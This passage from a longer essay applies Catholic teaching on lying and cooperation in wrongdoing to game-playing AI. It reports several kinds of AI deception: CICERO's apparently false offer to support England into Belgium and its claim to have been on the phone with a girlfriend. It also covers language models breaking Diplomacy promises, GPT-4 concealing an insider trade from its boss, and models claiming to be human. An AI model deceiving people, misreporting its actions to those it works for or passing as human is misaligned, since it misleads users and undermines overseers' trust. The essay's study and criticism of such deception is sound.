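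In one position that Bakhtin and colleagues describe, CICERO plays France and has just offered to end a damaging fight with England. If England agrees, CICERO predicts an 85 percent chance that the English fleet will withdraw, and pulls back its own. If England answers that it cannot trust France, CICERO predicts an attack and sends its fleet against Edinburgh. This is not treachery, because England refused the offer.

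### Teaching the program to mean what it says

The language model learned from nearly 13 million messages from online games, some of them lies. If the designers had paired each message with the orders its sender later gave, the model would have learned that "I will support you" sometimes goes with an attack.

They avoided this by training another model to predict moves from conversations, using only cases in which an automatic lie detector classified the player as truthful about his orders. This model then labeled each message with the moves its sender and recipient would most likely make if the conversation ended there. The language model learned from these labels to offer support when the plan included support. In a small test, the labels fitted the messages 97 percent of the time.

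The method worked fairly well. Experts checked CICERO's unfiltered messages in 126 positions and found that 93 percent matched its plan, compared with 76 percent for a version that saw neither the plan nor the board. In a separate test, the filter for contradictory messages caught about two-thirds of them.

Andrew Goff, an expert player who worked on CICERO, told Vice that the program performed better when it did not lie. He said it learned not to volunteer information but would usually answer a direct question honestly.

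An intent covers only moves, so it gave the designers little control over what CICERO said on other subjects, such as its reasons for an attack. Even some statements about moves had a weak basis, because the planner chose CICERO's move only for the current turn, and a model that imitated human players supplied the moves for later turns. When CICERO offered to leave England alone next year, the offer was based on a prediction of what a person would do rather than on a move the planner had chosen.

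### How replanning undoes the honesty

The larger problem is that CICERO replanned after every message. It might offer England support that it planned to give, then change its plan after a better proposal from Germany. The offer was honest when CICERO sent it, but none of the steps required it to tell England about the change.

CICERO's earlier words did have some influence on its later moves. In choosing a move, it maximized this sum:

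expected score + 0.003 × log(probability that a person would make this move after the same conversation)

Suppose that CICERO has offered to support England into Belgium, and that of 100 people who had written the same messages, 99 would give the support and one would attack. The second term then favors support by 0.003 × log(99), or about 0.014. If the whole game is worth one point, CICERO will attack whenever it expects to gain more than 0.014 of a point by doing so, which is small compared with its average league score of 0.258. CICERO's messages, which were strongly influenced by its plan, had only a weak influence on its next plan.

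### Forty games against people

CICERO played 40 games against 82 people between August 19 and October 13, 2022, in a league that allowed five minutes of negotiation per turn. It averaged 25.8 percent of the points in a game, more than twice its opponents' 12.4 percent, and ranked in the top 10 percent of participants who played more than one game. Among the 19 who played at least five games, it came second. It also won an eight-game tournament within the league.

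CICERO sent 5,277 messages over the 40 games, or about 132 a game, and Meta gives the average as 130. Bakhtin and colleagues also report 292 messages a game, which includes messages CICERO received.

### The offer of Belgium

Bakhtin and colleagues described CICERO as "largely honest and helpful" to the people it talked to. Mike Lewis, a member of the team, went further on social media, writing that it would "never intentionally backstab" anyone because its messages matched its current plans, though those plans sometimes changed.

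Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023) disputed both descriptions in *AI Deception* after reading transcripts of the games. They argued that to commit honestly, a player must mean the commitment when making it and then keep it. These two requirements closely resemble truthfulness and fidelity, and they thought CICERO had failed to meet either.

In Park and colleagues' main example, CICERO played France. According to the account published in 2024, which differs slightly from the preprint's, CICERO first agreed with Germany on a "Sealion" alliance against England, named after Germany's 1940 plan to invade Britain. It then offered to support an English move from the North Sea into Belgium. After England accepted, CICERO told Germany that England was counting on CICERO's support. At the end of the turn, it attacked England in Belgium.

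They also describe two betrayals that took longer. As France, CICERO agreed with England on a demilitarized zone, an area both sides promise to stay out of, but soon proposed to Germany a joint attack on England. As Austria, it attacked a Russian player after agreeing not to. When he asked why, it said it had expected him to take "the guaranteed gains in Turkey" and then turn on Austria. This may have been close to the truth, since CICERO predicts other players' moves. But an intent does not include reasons, so the answer may only have been what a person would typically say after a betrayal.

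Lewis's defense works for the two slower betrayals, because CICERO's plans could easily have changed between the agreement and the attack. Park and colleagues argue that it fails for the offer of Belgium, since CICERO had arranged to betray England before making it. If a human player had done this, it would be nearly conclusive evidence that the offer was dishonest.

The evidence about CICERO is less conclusive. The program may have planned to attack when it wrote to Germany, switched to planning support when it wrote to England, and switched back a moment later. Or its message to England may have contradicted its plan, as 7 percent of unfiltered messages did in the experts' test. The messages and orders alone are not enough to tell which happened. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) argues that researchers still lack examples of AI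 behavior that they can confidently label deceptive or honest, and this case shows why such examples are hard to find.

Even if the plan did change twice, the defense is weaker than it sounds. An English player who reads "I will support you" reasonably concludes that the French player has made up his mind. A person who wrote this knowing that his plans might reverse with every message would be claiming a decision he had not made, like Munro's player who offers two people the same support. CICERO learned to write such sentences from people, who write them when they have a settled plan.

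### How often CICERO broke its word

Park and colleagues collected examples, so their paper does not show how common such betrayals were. Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues tried to count them in *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (2024). They ran 24 games, totalling more than 200 hours of human play. Each game had two to four human players, who knew that at least one opponent was a program, and copies of CICERO filled the other seats. The human players marked each message they sent as truthful, neutral or a lie, and each one they received as true or false.

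CICERO won 20 of the 24 games. Copies of it held 99 of the 168 seats, so CICERO would have won about 14 games even if every player had been equally good.

The researchers used software to pick out moves a player had said he would make, and compared them with his final orders. They called a mismatch a broken commitment.

| Sender and recipient | Messages | Broken commitments |
|---|---|---|
| CICERO to a person | 6,960 | 53 (0.8%) |
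| CICERO to another copy | 13,319 | 77 (0.6%) |
| Person to CICERO | 5,151 | 63 (1.2%) |
| Person to another person | 2,276 | 35 (1.5%) |

By this count CICERO broke its commitments somewhat less often than people did, but the software that did the counting was often wrong. When experts checked a sample of about 4,800 messages, only 20 of the 39 that the software had flagged were broken commitments, and it had missed eight others. It also looked only for specific moves, so it could not detect a false offer of alliance. The difference between CICERO and the human players may be real, but the evidence for it is weak.

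The players, however, took 14.4 percent of CICERO's messages for lies, compared with 7.1 percent of one another's. They may have mistaken some of the program's confused messages for lies, or distrusted a machine. They also marked about 5 percent of their own messages to CICERO as lies, compared with 2 percent of their messages to other people.

CICERO's victories are weak evidence for Goff's view that honesty helps players win. Wongkamjan and colleagues also had copies of CICERO play 180 games against one another. In each game, only three of the seven players could send messages. Those who could discuss their moves gained at most about 0.2 of a supply center over those who sent random old messages, a difference that could be due to chance. Playing France instead of Russia added 2.8 centers. People may respond to honesty more than copies of CICERO do, but the program seems to have won mainly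 through good moves.

### Offers that are too good to be true

CICERO's planner can also help people spot a lie. In Wongkamjan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Should I Trust You?*, the researchers used its estimates of how well each player would do to judge proposals. Suppose England offers to support France into Belgium. The method calculates three numbers:

- The *bait* is what France would gain by accepting instead of following its own plan, if England keeps its word.
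- The *switch* is what France would lose, having accepted, if England did something else.
- The *edge* is what England would gain if France accepted and England followed a different plan.

Suppose France can expect a score of 0.20 if it follows its own plan, 0.26 if it accepts England's proposal and England helps, and 0.12 if it accepts and England attacks. The bait is the 0.06 France would gain over its own plan if England helps, and the switch is the 0.14 difference between England helping and attacking. A classifier flags or clears the message based on its wording and the three numbers.

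The researchers tested the classifier on 1,000 messages from the games Peskov and colleagues collected. Eighty of the messages were lies. The classifier caught 19 of them and wrongly flagged only one truthful message. A small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, caught more than half of the lies, but it flagged nearly half of all the messages, so its warnings were almost useless.

The classifier raised one false alarm, when a German player promised Russia not to interfere with a maneuver and kept the promise, though he could have gained by betraying Russia. The three numbers measure whether a player would gain by lying, which can be true of an honest player too. The method also missed most lies that did not propose a specific move, such as false professions of friendship.

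The researchers then ran the classifier on a much larger collection of games, including some that CICERO had played. It flagged 1.4 percent of the messages, and human reviewers agreed with 73 percent of those flags. The reviewers judged by whether the sender's orders matched his proposal, so they could tell that a player had not done what he said, but not whether he had meant it at the time.

### Language models that play without special training

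By 2025, general-purpose language models could play full games of Diplomacy from a written description of the board. In *Democratizing Diplomacy*, Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2025) had each model play France in 20 games against six copies of Devstral, a small model. OpenAI's o3 scored highest, just ahead of Kimi-K2, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI.

For four of the models, the researchers also tracked promises over eight games each. One copy of GPT-4o picked out France's promises, and another judged whether its next orders kept them. Overall, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash broke 35 percent of its promises and Kimi-K2 broke 51 percent, with the other two in between. The rates depended heavily on the kind of promise:

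| Share of promises broken | Not to attack | To stay out of the way | To join an attack | To support a unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 19% | 10% | 60% | 66% |
| Qwen3 | 34% | 25% | 62% | 74% |
| Mistral Small | 29% | 23% | 78% | 76% |
| Kimi-K2 | 49% | 30% | 62% | 72% |

Duffy and colleagues suggest that the models kept the promises that required little sacrifice and broke those that would have restricted them most. A simpler explanation for much of the pattern is that support orders are hard to write correctly, and the models often got them wrong. Between 6 and 14 percent of all orders in the benchmark games were invalid. A player who does nothing keeps a promise to stay out of the way but breaks a promise of support, so many of these betrayals may have been mistakes.

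Promises not to attack are a better guide to a model's readiness to betray, since breaking one usually requires ordering an attack. Kimi-K2 broke about half of these and Gemini fewer than one in five. Kimi-K2 would still have broken about 48 percent if it had made the same mix of promises as Gemini, so the kinds of promise they made do not explain the gap. But these results come from only eight games per model, and three runs of the GPT-4o judge on 50 messages showed only moderate agreement.

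The two highest scorers also seemed to treat allies differently. The other players stayed on good terms with o3 even when it had a large army, but not with Kimi-K2. When the researchers removed all negotiation, o3's lead over Kimi-K2 grew from 0.65 to 3.1 points. They suspect that good relations had kept o3 from taking its allies' territory. If so, o3 showed a kind of fidelity in practice, but the researchers did not test this explanation directly.

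In another experiment, the researchers told models playing Turkey, which every other power regarded as an enemy, to win the others over using an assigned method. Lies and sincere apologies worked much better than reasoned argument or appeals to fairness. This shows that the small model playing the other powers was easy to fool. It doesn't show that the models playing Turkey would have lied without being told to. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may behave differently.

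The 35 to 51 percent and CICERO's 0.8 percent have different denominators. Duffy and colleagues divided the number of broken promises by the number of promises, while Wongkamjan and colleagues divided by all messages, including greetings and questions. The figures therefore don't show that CICERO was forty or sixty times as faithful.

### Judging four messages

The Catholic writers on lying judged people, so the fairest way to apply their views to these games is to imagine that a person sent each message. Human players did send two of the four messages below.

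In an example from Bakhtin and colleagues, CICERO plays England and plans to send an army to Norway and a fleet to the Barents Sea, a hostile move against Russia. It mentions both to Germany but asks Russia only about the army: "Do you have a problem with me putting an army in Nwy?"

This is concealment without a false statement. Aquinas would let a player keep quiet about the fleet, as he lets a general keep quiet about an ambush. Tollefsen allows players to mislead one another with the truth, and neither Grisez nor Austriaco would object. Only Brower's reading of Aquinas raises a doubt. On that reading, if the player means his polite question to convey to Russia that he has no hostile plans, he has indirectly asserted something false. That seems to read too much into a question about one army, but the objection would be stronger if the player added "I only want us to be friends."

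In one of the games that Peskov and colleagues collected, a human playing Russia told Turkey, "I will move Ukraine to gal" (Galicia), and asked for support. The player marked the message as a lie.

Here the player misstated his present intention. Aquinas, Skalko and Brower would call this a lie, though presumably a venial one when only a game is at stake. Tollefsen would agree unless he was willing to treat negotiations as he treats an actor's lines. Austriaco could excuse the player because the rules of Diplomacy permit lying, which makes the player's words only a move in the game. Grisez's verdict is less clear. He excuses bluffs that nobody understands as self-expression, but the Turkish player answered that he didn't mind supporting the move, and seems to have taken the message as a real plan.

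In one of the games that Wongkamjan and colleagues ran, a German player asked France to help keep Burgundy clear. The French player, also human, answered, "Yes, we can do that", marked the answer as truthful, and then moved into Burgundy.

If he marked it honestly, he made an agreement and later abandoned it, which is not a lie on any of these views. The German player can complain only of a broken promise, and cannot complain even of that if the answer, like most talk in Diplomacy, only stated a plan.

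**Support into Belgium.** CICERO's offer to England could belong with either of the last two cases. If a person had made it after settling on the attack with Germany, he would have misstated his present intention, and Aquinas would call the offer a lie. If he had also meant England to take it as a promise, he would have broken faith when he attacked. Tollefsen would condemn the offer for the same reason as the message about Galicia. Austriaco could again say that it was only a move in the game. He might add that an offer of help is a commissive, an act of committing oneself, so an insincere offer would strictly be a false promise rather than a lie, even outside a game.

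If the person instead really did change his mind before writing to England, and again afterward, he abandoned an agreement but did not lie, unless he knew that his mind was not made up. But these changes of mind are hard to believe of someone who then told Germany that England was counting on him. He knew that England believed something false, and he still had time to correct it.

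## Who deceives when a machine bluffs?

An obvious objection to judging CICERO's messages as if a person had sent them is that no person did. By Aquinas's definition, a liar must have a mind that the words contradict and a will to say something false. If CICERO had neither, its offer to support England into Belgium was no more a lie than the wrong time on a stopped clock, even though England acted on it.

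### Why a program might be unable to lie

In *Lying*, Aquinas wrote that asserting something takes reason, because the speaker has to compare a sign with what it signifies. He thought animals also reveal things by their cries and movements, but do so by instinct, without intending to express anything. A plover can lead a fox away from its nest by trailing one wing as though it were broken. On Aquinas's view, the plover has not lied, because it has not asserted that its wing is broken.

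In Question 12 of another part of the *Summa*, Aquinas described the kind of intention that the plover lacks. To intend something is to tend toward it, which he thought could happen in two ways. An arrow tends toward the target because an archer has aimed it, while the archer tends toward the target by directing the arrow there. Directing it requires reason, since he has to see how one thing leads to another, and only the archer intends in the proper sense. Aquinas put animals with the arrow, because instinct moves them to ends they did not set for themselves.

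These remarks supply most of an argument that a program cannot lie:

1. To lie is to assert something one believes is false.
2. To assert something is to use a sign with the intention of expressing it.
3. Only a being with reason and will can intend anything in the proper sense.
4. A program has neither. It moves toward ends that people have set for it.
5. So a program asserts nothing and cannot lie.

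The first three premises are Aquinas's, and the fourth is close to what the Church now teaches about AI. *Antiqua et Nova* (2025), issued by the Vatican's offices for doctrine and culture, says that AI can perform tasks but cannot think, and that humans, unlike machines, are truly moral agents. It acknowledges that some systems learn by themselves and take paths that nobody can reconstruct, but holds that they "ultimately pursue goals that humans have assigned to them".

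Pope Leo XIV has taken the same position. On October 30, 2026, he told a meeting of AI scientists, "Machines are tools, not persons." *Report from the Vatican*, by the cognitive scientist Marcus (2026), reproduces the passage. The Pontifical Academy for Life had organized the meeting with the Future of Life Institute, according to Catholic Culture's *Pope offers scientists 5 considerations in guiding AI’s development*. Quoting his own encyclical on AI, *Magnifica Humanitas*, Leo said that machines have no experiences and no body, feel neither joy nor pain, and do not know from within what friendship or responsibility means. He warned that giving them legal personhood could hide human responsibility and leave injured people facing "a faceless entity".

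The fourth premise is the hardest to establish. At least for Aquinas, it requires showing that a program lacks intellect and will. Lacking a body and feelings would not be enough, because he thought that demons lie even though they have no bodies, and so none of the feelings that depend on a body. The analogy with animals helps less than it seems to, because a plover has desires, which a poker program does not, but the program compares thousands of ways to reach an end, and Aquinas took that kind of comparison as a sign of reason.

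The Vatican replies that when people call a machine intelligent, they mean only that it produces suitable responses, however it produces them. This is convincing for a poker program, whose strategy is a very large set of probabilities, and fairly convincing for CICERO. It is less obviously right for a system that can discuss its plans in fluent English. The Vatican is itself careful at one point, writing that AI "cannot currently replicate moral discernment".

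### Deceiving without a mind

Many AI researchers avoid the dispute about minds by defining deception through behavior. Francis Rhys Ward and three colleagues published a formal definition of this kind in 2023. As Starace, Baumgaertner and Soule (2026), in *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI*, restate it, one agent deceives another about a claim if:

- the first agent intentionally causes the second agent's decision;
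- the second agent believes the claim, and the claim is false;
- the first agent does not believe it.

Ward and his colleagues define belief and intention by what an agent would do. An agent believes a claim if it acts as though it had observed that the claim was true, and would act differently if it had observed that it was false. An agent intends an outcome if that outcome is its reason for choosing one policy over another. To test this, suppose the outcome would happen anyway. If the other policy would then serve the agent just as well, the outcome was the reason.

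Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023), in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, apply the definition to a small war game. An army is strong nine times in ten and weak otherwise. It can defend or retreat, and its enemy sees this choice but not the army's strength. The enemy wants to attack only a weak army. The army earns 2 points if the enemy does not attack, and 1 more for defending when strong or retreating when weak.

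The army does best if it always defends, and the enemy does best if it attacks only an army that retreats. A weak army then earns 2 points by defending but would earn only 1 by retreating, because the enemy would attack. If the enemy were certain not to attack, the weak army would rather retreat and earn 3. It therefore defends in order to prevent the attack, which counts as intent under Ward's test. The enemy behaves as it would if it had seen a strong army, so it falsely believes that the army is strong. The army knows that it is weak. All three conditions hold, and even a simple program that learns only this game can meet them.

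Later definitions require less. *AI Deception: Risks, Dynamics, and Controls* (2025), a survey of the field, counts any signal as deceptive if it produces a false belief and an outcome that serves the system's objectives, regardless of the system's mental states, so the plover's signal to the fox would count as deceptive.

Aquinas could agree about the plover, since he granted that an ambush misleads the enemy and denied only that it is a fraud. The two sides therefore disagree less than they seem to. The functional definitions cover feints, omissions and misleading truths as well as false statements, while the argument from Aquinas is about lies. Someone can consistently hold that a program deceives people but cannot lie to them.

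Even the word "deceives" may be too strong. Smith and colleagues observe that an agent without beliefs "can't really mislead". They accept a functional view of belief themselves, but point out that a language model's beliefs are less stable than a person's or an animal's and depend far more on context.

Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, shows how easily an observer who looks only at results can mistake a system for a deceiver. He imagines a system that flips two coins. The first determines whether it announces that it will trade on inside information, and the second determines whether it announces that it will admit the trade to the user. One time in four, it announces that it will make the trade and hide it, but nothing in the system selected concealment for its effect on the user. For Shkolnikov, deceit requires that misleading someone helps explain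 why the system produced the output. A person may still supply the goal that the deceit serves.

### A poker program, CICERO and GPT-4

Aquinas's followers have little to argue about when a poker program only bets, because a bet asserts nothing, whoever makes it. The functional test, more strangely, counts Ben as having a false belief when he folds to the program's bluff, because he acts as he would if he had seen that it held a winning hand. He really thinks only that a winning hand is likely. But it is hard to show that the program intends him to fold, since at equilibrium a bluff earns no more than giving up the hand. If Ben kept calling half the time, the program could stop bluffing and lose nothing.

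The bluffs make sense only because Ben would notice the change and start folding. The bluffing policy therefore works by keeping him uncertain over many hands. Shkolnikov treats poker bluffs as a clear case of misrepresentation raising the player's winnings, and he is right about the policy as a whole, though not about each bluff.

Whether a sentence from CICERO counts as functional deception depends on why the program produced it. If the program planned to support England when it wrote to England, then by the behavioral test it believed what it wrote. If the language model produced a sentence that contradicted the plan, that was a malfunction, and Starace and colleagues exclude errors from their definition. In either case, the offer of Belgium was not functional deception, but it would have been if the program had chosen the sentence because it would fool England.

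One part of CICERO, the filter against giving too much away, did choose messages for their effect on other players. That filter may be why the polite question to Russia about an army in Norway left out the fleet. If so, the question is closer to functional deception than the offer of Belgium is. Aquinas, however, would judge the offer to be worse if people had sent the messages, because he allows silence but forbids false statements.

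CICERO had a plan separate from its messages, so someone with the program's full records could compare the two. A language model may have no such plan. Shkolnikov describes asking one to choose a secret number from 1 to 10 and reply only "DONE". If the same game is repeated with no randomness until the final question, the model is in an identical state each time, yet it may answer 7 in one run and 3 in another, so it had not settled on either number beforehand. This is also a reason for caution when a model explains an earlier move, as CICERO did after attacking Russia.

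Writing the plan down before acting is better evidence. In a 2023 experiment summarized in *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), researchers had GPT-4 play a stock portfolio manager. It received an email saying that the company needed better results, and a tip from an insider about a profitable trade. In some runs it made the trade and then had to report to its boss. Its private reasoning included the sentence "I can't admit to acting on insider information", followed by a plan to write something that would not raise suspicion.

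GPT-4 is now an old model, but the case is still a good test because here the report contradicts something that looks very much like a mind. Shkolnikov objects that the experimenters supplied the role and the pressure, and he compares such a model to a person reading out a misleading script that somebody else wrote. Instructions that strongly discouraged insider trading made the model much less likely to do it.

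That comparison helps the model less than he suggests. The experimenters had not told GPT-4 to lie, so the false report was not in the script. And in Aquinas's view, a person who knowingly reads a false statement to someone who will believe it has lied, even if someone else wrote it. Where a strategy came from helps decide who else is to blame, but it does not show that the reader is innocent.

In Shkolnikov's own experiments with two families of open models, changing what the recipient already knew could also change how strongly the model favored a false answer. Coin flips cannot explain this effect, and a liar's choices depend on the listener's ignorance in the same way. He concludes that even this does not prove that the model is an agent in its own right, and a defender of the fourth premise would agree. On that view, the written plan is more output, and it may not even guide the model's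 other output. In the games that Kingston and colleagues ran, small models' moves often did not fit the beliefs they stated. Still, GPT-4's plan is a better reason to think the premise is false than anything a poker program does.

### The axe and the carpenter

If a program cannot sin, the people who built or used it may still have sinned. Aquinas used the example of an axe to explain how one thing acts through another. An axe cuts because it is sharp, but it makes a bench only when a carpenter moves it, and the bench resembles the design in the carpenter's mind, not the axe. Aquinas called the carpenter the principal cause and the axe an instrumental cause. A carpenter who uses an axe to break down a neighbor's door is responsible for the damage.

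People can lie through instruments. A man who writes a false letter has lied even if he is asleep when it arrives. The Vatican makes a similar point about AI in *Antiqua et Nova*, which reserves "full moral causality" for persons and asks for accountability at every stage of a system's use.

Several people are usually responsible for a program, and moralists have separate distinctions for helping with another person's wrongdoing. Alphonsus Liguori gave these their standard form in the eighteenth century. A person cooperates formally if he shares the wrongdoer's bad purpose, like a lookout who wants the robbery to succeed. He cooperates materially if he helps without sharing that purpose, like a shopkeeper who sells the robber a ladder. Formal cooperation is always wrong. Material cooperation can be permissible if the helper's act is not wrong in itself and he has a good enough reason. The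 reason must be stronger if the harm is serious or his help is close to the deed. Innocent XI's decree condemning strict mental reservation also rejected the claim that a servant who carries a ladder for his master's sexual assault avoids mortal sin if he fears losing his job.

Cooperation in wrongdoing requires a human wrongdoer, and on the Vatican's view a program can no more be one than an axe can. If a program's false offer is a lie, it must be some person's lie, and only then can other people be accomplices. If the bluff would be innocent coming from a human player, as a silent bet is, there is no wrong for anyone to share.

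### Choosing a falsehood and choosing a policy

The simplest case is a designer who writes the words himself, such as one who has a poker program display "I have aces" whenever its hand is worthless. He knows what the sentence means and that it will be false every time. If a player would be lying by saying it at that table, then the designer is lying. He can lie without knowing who will read the sentence or when, just as a merchant can by putting a false label on a bottle.

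Most designers choose a policy rather than individual moves. A program for the coin game that van Ditmarsch and colleagues studied would sometimes announce "heads" when the coin was tails. Its designer does not choose any particular false announcement, but he needs some announcements to be false because the program cannot profit otherwise. Aquinas held that we can intend the steps toward our final goal as well as the goal itself, and false announcements are one of this designer's steps. He resembles a commander who orders false radio traffic and leaves the wording to others. Only a defense that excuses the player's announcements, such as Austriaco's, will excuse the designer.

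A designer who rewards a Diplomacy program only for winning has not yet accepted lying as a way to win. Winning does not require lies, and he may hope that honest play will do better, as Andrew Goff found with CICERO. But if he sees the program making false offers during training and continues to reward the victories they bring, he has accepted those offers as a way to win and can no longer say that he wanted only the victories.

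He might prefer not to look, but Aquinas says elsewhere in the *Summa* that an act can be made better or worse by consequences the person did not foresee, as well as by those he did, if they usually follow from that kind of act. Only rare, accidental consequences are excluded. False offers are hardly rare accidents when a program learns from human Diplomacy players and is rewarded for beating them.

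Starace and colleagues are stricter. They hold that ignorance of a program's deceptive function does not excuse its developer, and that failing to understand the program makes matters worse. They argue that a developer who has a program promote a claim without encoding it as true has made an explicit design choice. But they also report tests in which leading models deceived people although nobody had designed or trained them to do so, which means no developer made such a choice. Aquinas's rule deals with these cases better because under it a developer's responsibility depends on what the developer could have expected, and developers can expect more once someone has published such results.

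It also matters what a designer could have done to prevent deception. Sahbane and colleagues trained programs with a check that rejected any policy meeting Ward's definition of deception. In the war game, the deceptive army averages 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 2 = 2.9 points and the honest one 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 1 = 2.8, so honesty lowers the average by only 0.1 points. But the check examines every possible situation, which is feasible in a toy game and hopeless in Diplomacy. CICERO's designers used labels and filters instead, which let some contradictions through. The designers foresaw these failures, but this is far from willing a lie, because they did not want the failures or gain by them, and they took reasonable trouble to prevent them.

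### The operator and the spectator

Suppose Carla enters a Diplomacy program in an online league under her own account and leaves it to play unattended. She doesn't choose its words, but she has decided to let it make offers to six other players in her name. The Vatican writes that people who use AI for a task and follow its results "are ultimately responsible for the power they have delegated". If Carla knows that the program wins by false offers and enters it for that reason, she is the carpenter in this game, and any lies are hers. A designer who built it for such customers shares her purpose and cooperates formally, while one who sold her a general-purpose language model cooperates at most materially.

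If Carla had good reason to think the program honest, she has not lied. A player may then have lost Belgium to a false offer even though no one lied. But the moralists never made every remedy depend on guilt. In *Restitution*, Aquinas distinguishes wrongfully taking a thing from merely possessing it, and requires a person who holds someone else's property to give it back even if she did nothing wrong in getting it. If Carla's poker program wins $500 because a fault in the website lets it read the other players' cards, she must return the money as soon as she finds out.

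A spectator is in a different position because he contributes nothing. Aquinas's list of ways to share in an injustice includes commanding it, advising it and taking part in it, but also keeping silent, failing to prevent it and failing to report it. He thought the last three create a duty of restitution only for people whose office requires them to act, such as rulers. A fan watching the game on a stream can therefore enjoy a clever betrayal without answering for it. But a league official who sees on that stream that a program is reading other players' private messages has to stop the game.

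## Playing against people who do not know it is a machine

Neither a league official nor the other players can stop a program that reads private messages unless they know that a program is playing. Rebello, Grisez and Austriaco all excuse tricks in games because the players know what they have joined, but they had human players in mind.

A player must know the rules to agree to be misled, so a small child who joins a game of Cockroach Poker without an explanation has not agreed. De Lugo and Ballerini disagreed about whether a player must also know how good his opponent is. The question of whether he must know if his opponent is human hardly mattered until programs could pass for people, as CICERO did in 2022.

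### What CICERO's opponents knew

CICERO played its league games on webDiplomacy, which hid the players' usernames until each game was over. Bakhtin and colleagues explain that the site tells its users that it has taken part in AI research and that certain game modes let them play against AI agents. Nobody told the players in these 40 games that CICERO was among them. Meta told them all when the research ended. Brown, Dinan and colleagues (2022) write in *Supplementary Materials for Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* that Meta then asked the players for consent to publish their conversations with the program and gave them a way to contact the researchers.

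In 72 hours of play, nobody sent a message during a game suggesting that he thought he was playing a machine. In a chat after a game, one player mentioned a suspicion about one of CICERO's accounts, but the others did not pursue it. CICERO made mistakes and contradicted its own plans. Bakhtin and colleagues suspect that it went undetected anyway because people make similar mistakes when they have only five minutes to negotiate.

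A blog post from that November, *FAIR made an agent capable of playing Diplomacy well at blitz speed* (2022), treats the site's terms as a warning that any opponent might be automated. If that reading is right, CICERO's opponents were in much the same position as Ben, who knows that Anna may misname a card but not which one. But a notice that *certain* modes include AI agents suggests that the others do not, so someone who read it carefully and then joined an ordinary league would have had more reason to expect human opponents. Taking part in AI research also doesn't have to mean letting programs into games, since the site had also supplied Meta with the records of 125,261 past games.

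Brown and colleagues gave two reasons for not telling the players that CICERO was in the game. They wanted to see how well it could pass as human, and they expected that players who knew about it would try to find it and then favor it or gang up on it. Their earlier experiments with a version of Diplomacy without negotiation had given some evidence for this, since several players said they had tried to identify the program in order to attack it, though they often failed.

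The first reason does not require secrecy. In the test Alan Turing proposed in 1950, the judge knows that one of the two parties he is questioning is a machine and tries to work out which. The second reason is better, but it also strengthens the players' complaint. If knowing about CICERO would have changed whom they trusted, Meta withheld information that mattered to their play.

The blog post's author wanted someone to repeat the study after warning the players. In the games that Wongkamjan and colleagues ran in 2024, the human players knew that they faced at least one program, and CICERO still usually won. This suggests that Meta could have told the players and still had a strong result. However, these games are weak evidence about whether players would gang up on a known program, because copies of CICERO held most of the seats.

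Asking the players for consent afterward gave them control over their messages, but it came too late for them to decide whether to play against CICERO. They had staked no money, so CICERO's victories left nothing to repay. But CICERO also came first in a tournament field of 21, ahead of people who had no chance to object to its entry. The organizers could correct that by ranking the human players separately.

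### The girlfriend on the phone

Park and colleagues report that CICERO's servers once failed for ten minutes in the middle of a game. When CICERO came back, a human player asked where it had been. CICERO answered that it was on the phone with its "gf" (girlfriend). Park and colleagues thought this answer might have won the player's trust by making CICERO seem human.

If a person had gone to make tea and then given the same excuse, even Austriaco would probably call it a lie, though a small one. A defender could say that the excuse was part of the game, since a Diplomacy player who falls silent may be plotting with someone else and has a reason to explain himself, and the rulebook lets players say anything they wish. But the question was about the person at the keyboard, and so was the answer about a girlfriend. The excuse works only if the other player takes it as a remark from outside the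 game, like Anna's story about catching a train.

CICERO's answer misled the player about the phone call and also confirmed his assumption that he was playing against a person. Mike Lewis's defense that the program's messages matched its current plans does not apply to this answer, because those plans covered only moves. CICERO had learned from messages written by people, who could truthfully mention a phone call or a girlfriend. The designers had added rules against off-topic messages, but the rules did not stop this one.

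Although nobody at Meta chose the sentence, a program that imitates people's conversation will usually talk as if it were a person. By Aquinas's rule about usual consequences, its designers share responsibility for this. They have less excuse here than for a message that contradicted CICERO's plan, because they tried to prevent those messages, while passing as human was one of the things they were testing.

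Newer models still make such claims. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests AI models, asked 784 people in 49 countries how they would find out whether they were talking to a machine. Only 31 percent of the questions they wrote were direct. Others included "Are you married?" and a request for a cupcake recipe. UK AISI's *RealityTest* then put the questions to 17 text models. When asked directly, the models said they were AI between 8 and 92 percent of the time, depending on the model. Adding the instruction "Never say you are AI" lowered every model's rate to between 3 and 27 percent.

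The researchers sorted the answers into admissions, evasions and explicit claims to be human. Aquinas would distinguish the last two, because someone who changes the subject has only concealed what he is. A low rate of admission therefore doesn't show how often a model made a false claim. Wynne's *Is This a Bot?* gives better evidence of that. He tested eight leading models, and seven claimed to be human without being told to when the task rewarded it. All eight hid what they were when told to.

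The person who writes such an instruction can say that he only asked for silence. That is a fair defense if the program declines to answer when a customer asks directly, but not if he knows it will say it is human and leaves the instruction in place.

### Bots on poker sites

Undisclosed AI players are more serious in online poker, where people lose money to them. Poker sites generally ban them. PokerStars, one of the largest, forbids using artificial intelligence in play and requires users to make every move themselves. The rule applies to weak programs as well as strong ones.

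To find bots, sites look at how fast an account acts, how its mouse moves, how many hours it plays without a break, and whether several accounts make unusually similar decisions. They may also ask a player to solve a puzzle mid-game or send a video of himself playing. Players look for bots too. In 2015, Omaha players on PokerStars compared statistics and reported a group of accounts that played almost identically and seemed to have won about $1.5 million.

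Between December 2018 and March 2019, partypoker closed 277 bot accounts and distributed about $735,000 from those accounts to players who had faced the bots, an average of roughly $2,650 per account. In 2024 *Bloomberg Businessweek* traced a large, long-running bot business to a group that began as students in Omsk, Siberia. Poker sites' figures cover only the bots they catch, so nobody knows how much the rest win.

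A bot's bluffs, like Anna's silent bets, are not lies. The operator does wrong by agreeing to the site's rules, including the rule that he play his own hands, and then breaking them while other people stake money on the understanding that everyone will follow them. If he never meant to keep the rule, he also lied when he accepted it. He is not excused even if regular players know that bots are common, just as a man who marks his cards is not excused because cheating is common in his town. He owes restitution, and a confessor would have told him to make payments much like partypoker's.

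### Superior skill and a different kind of opponent

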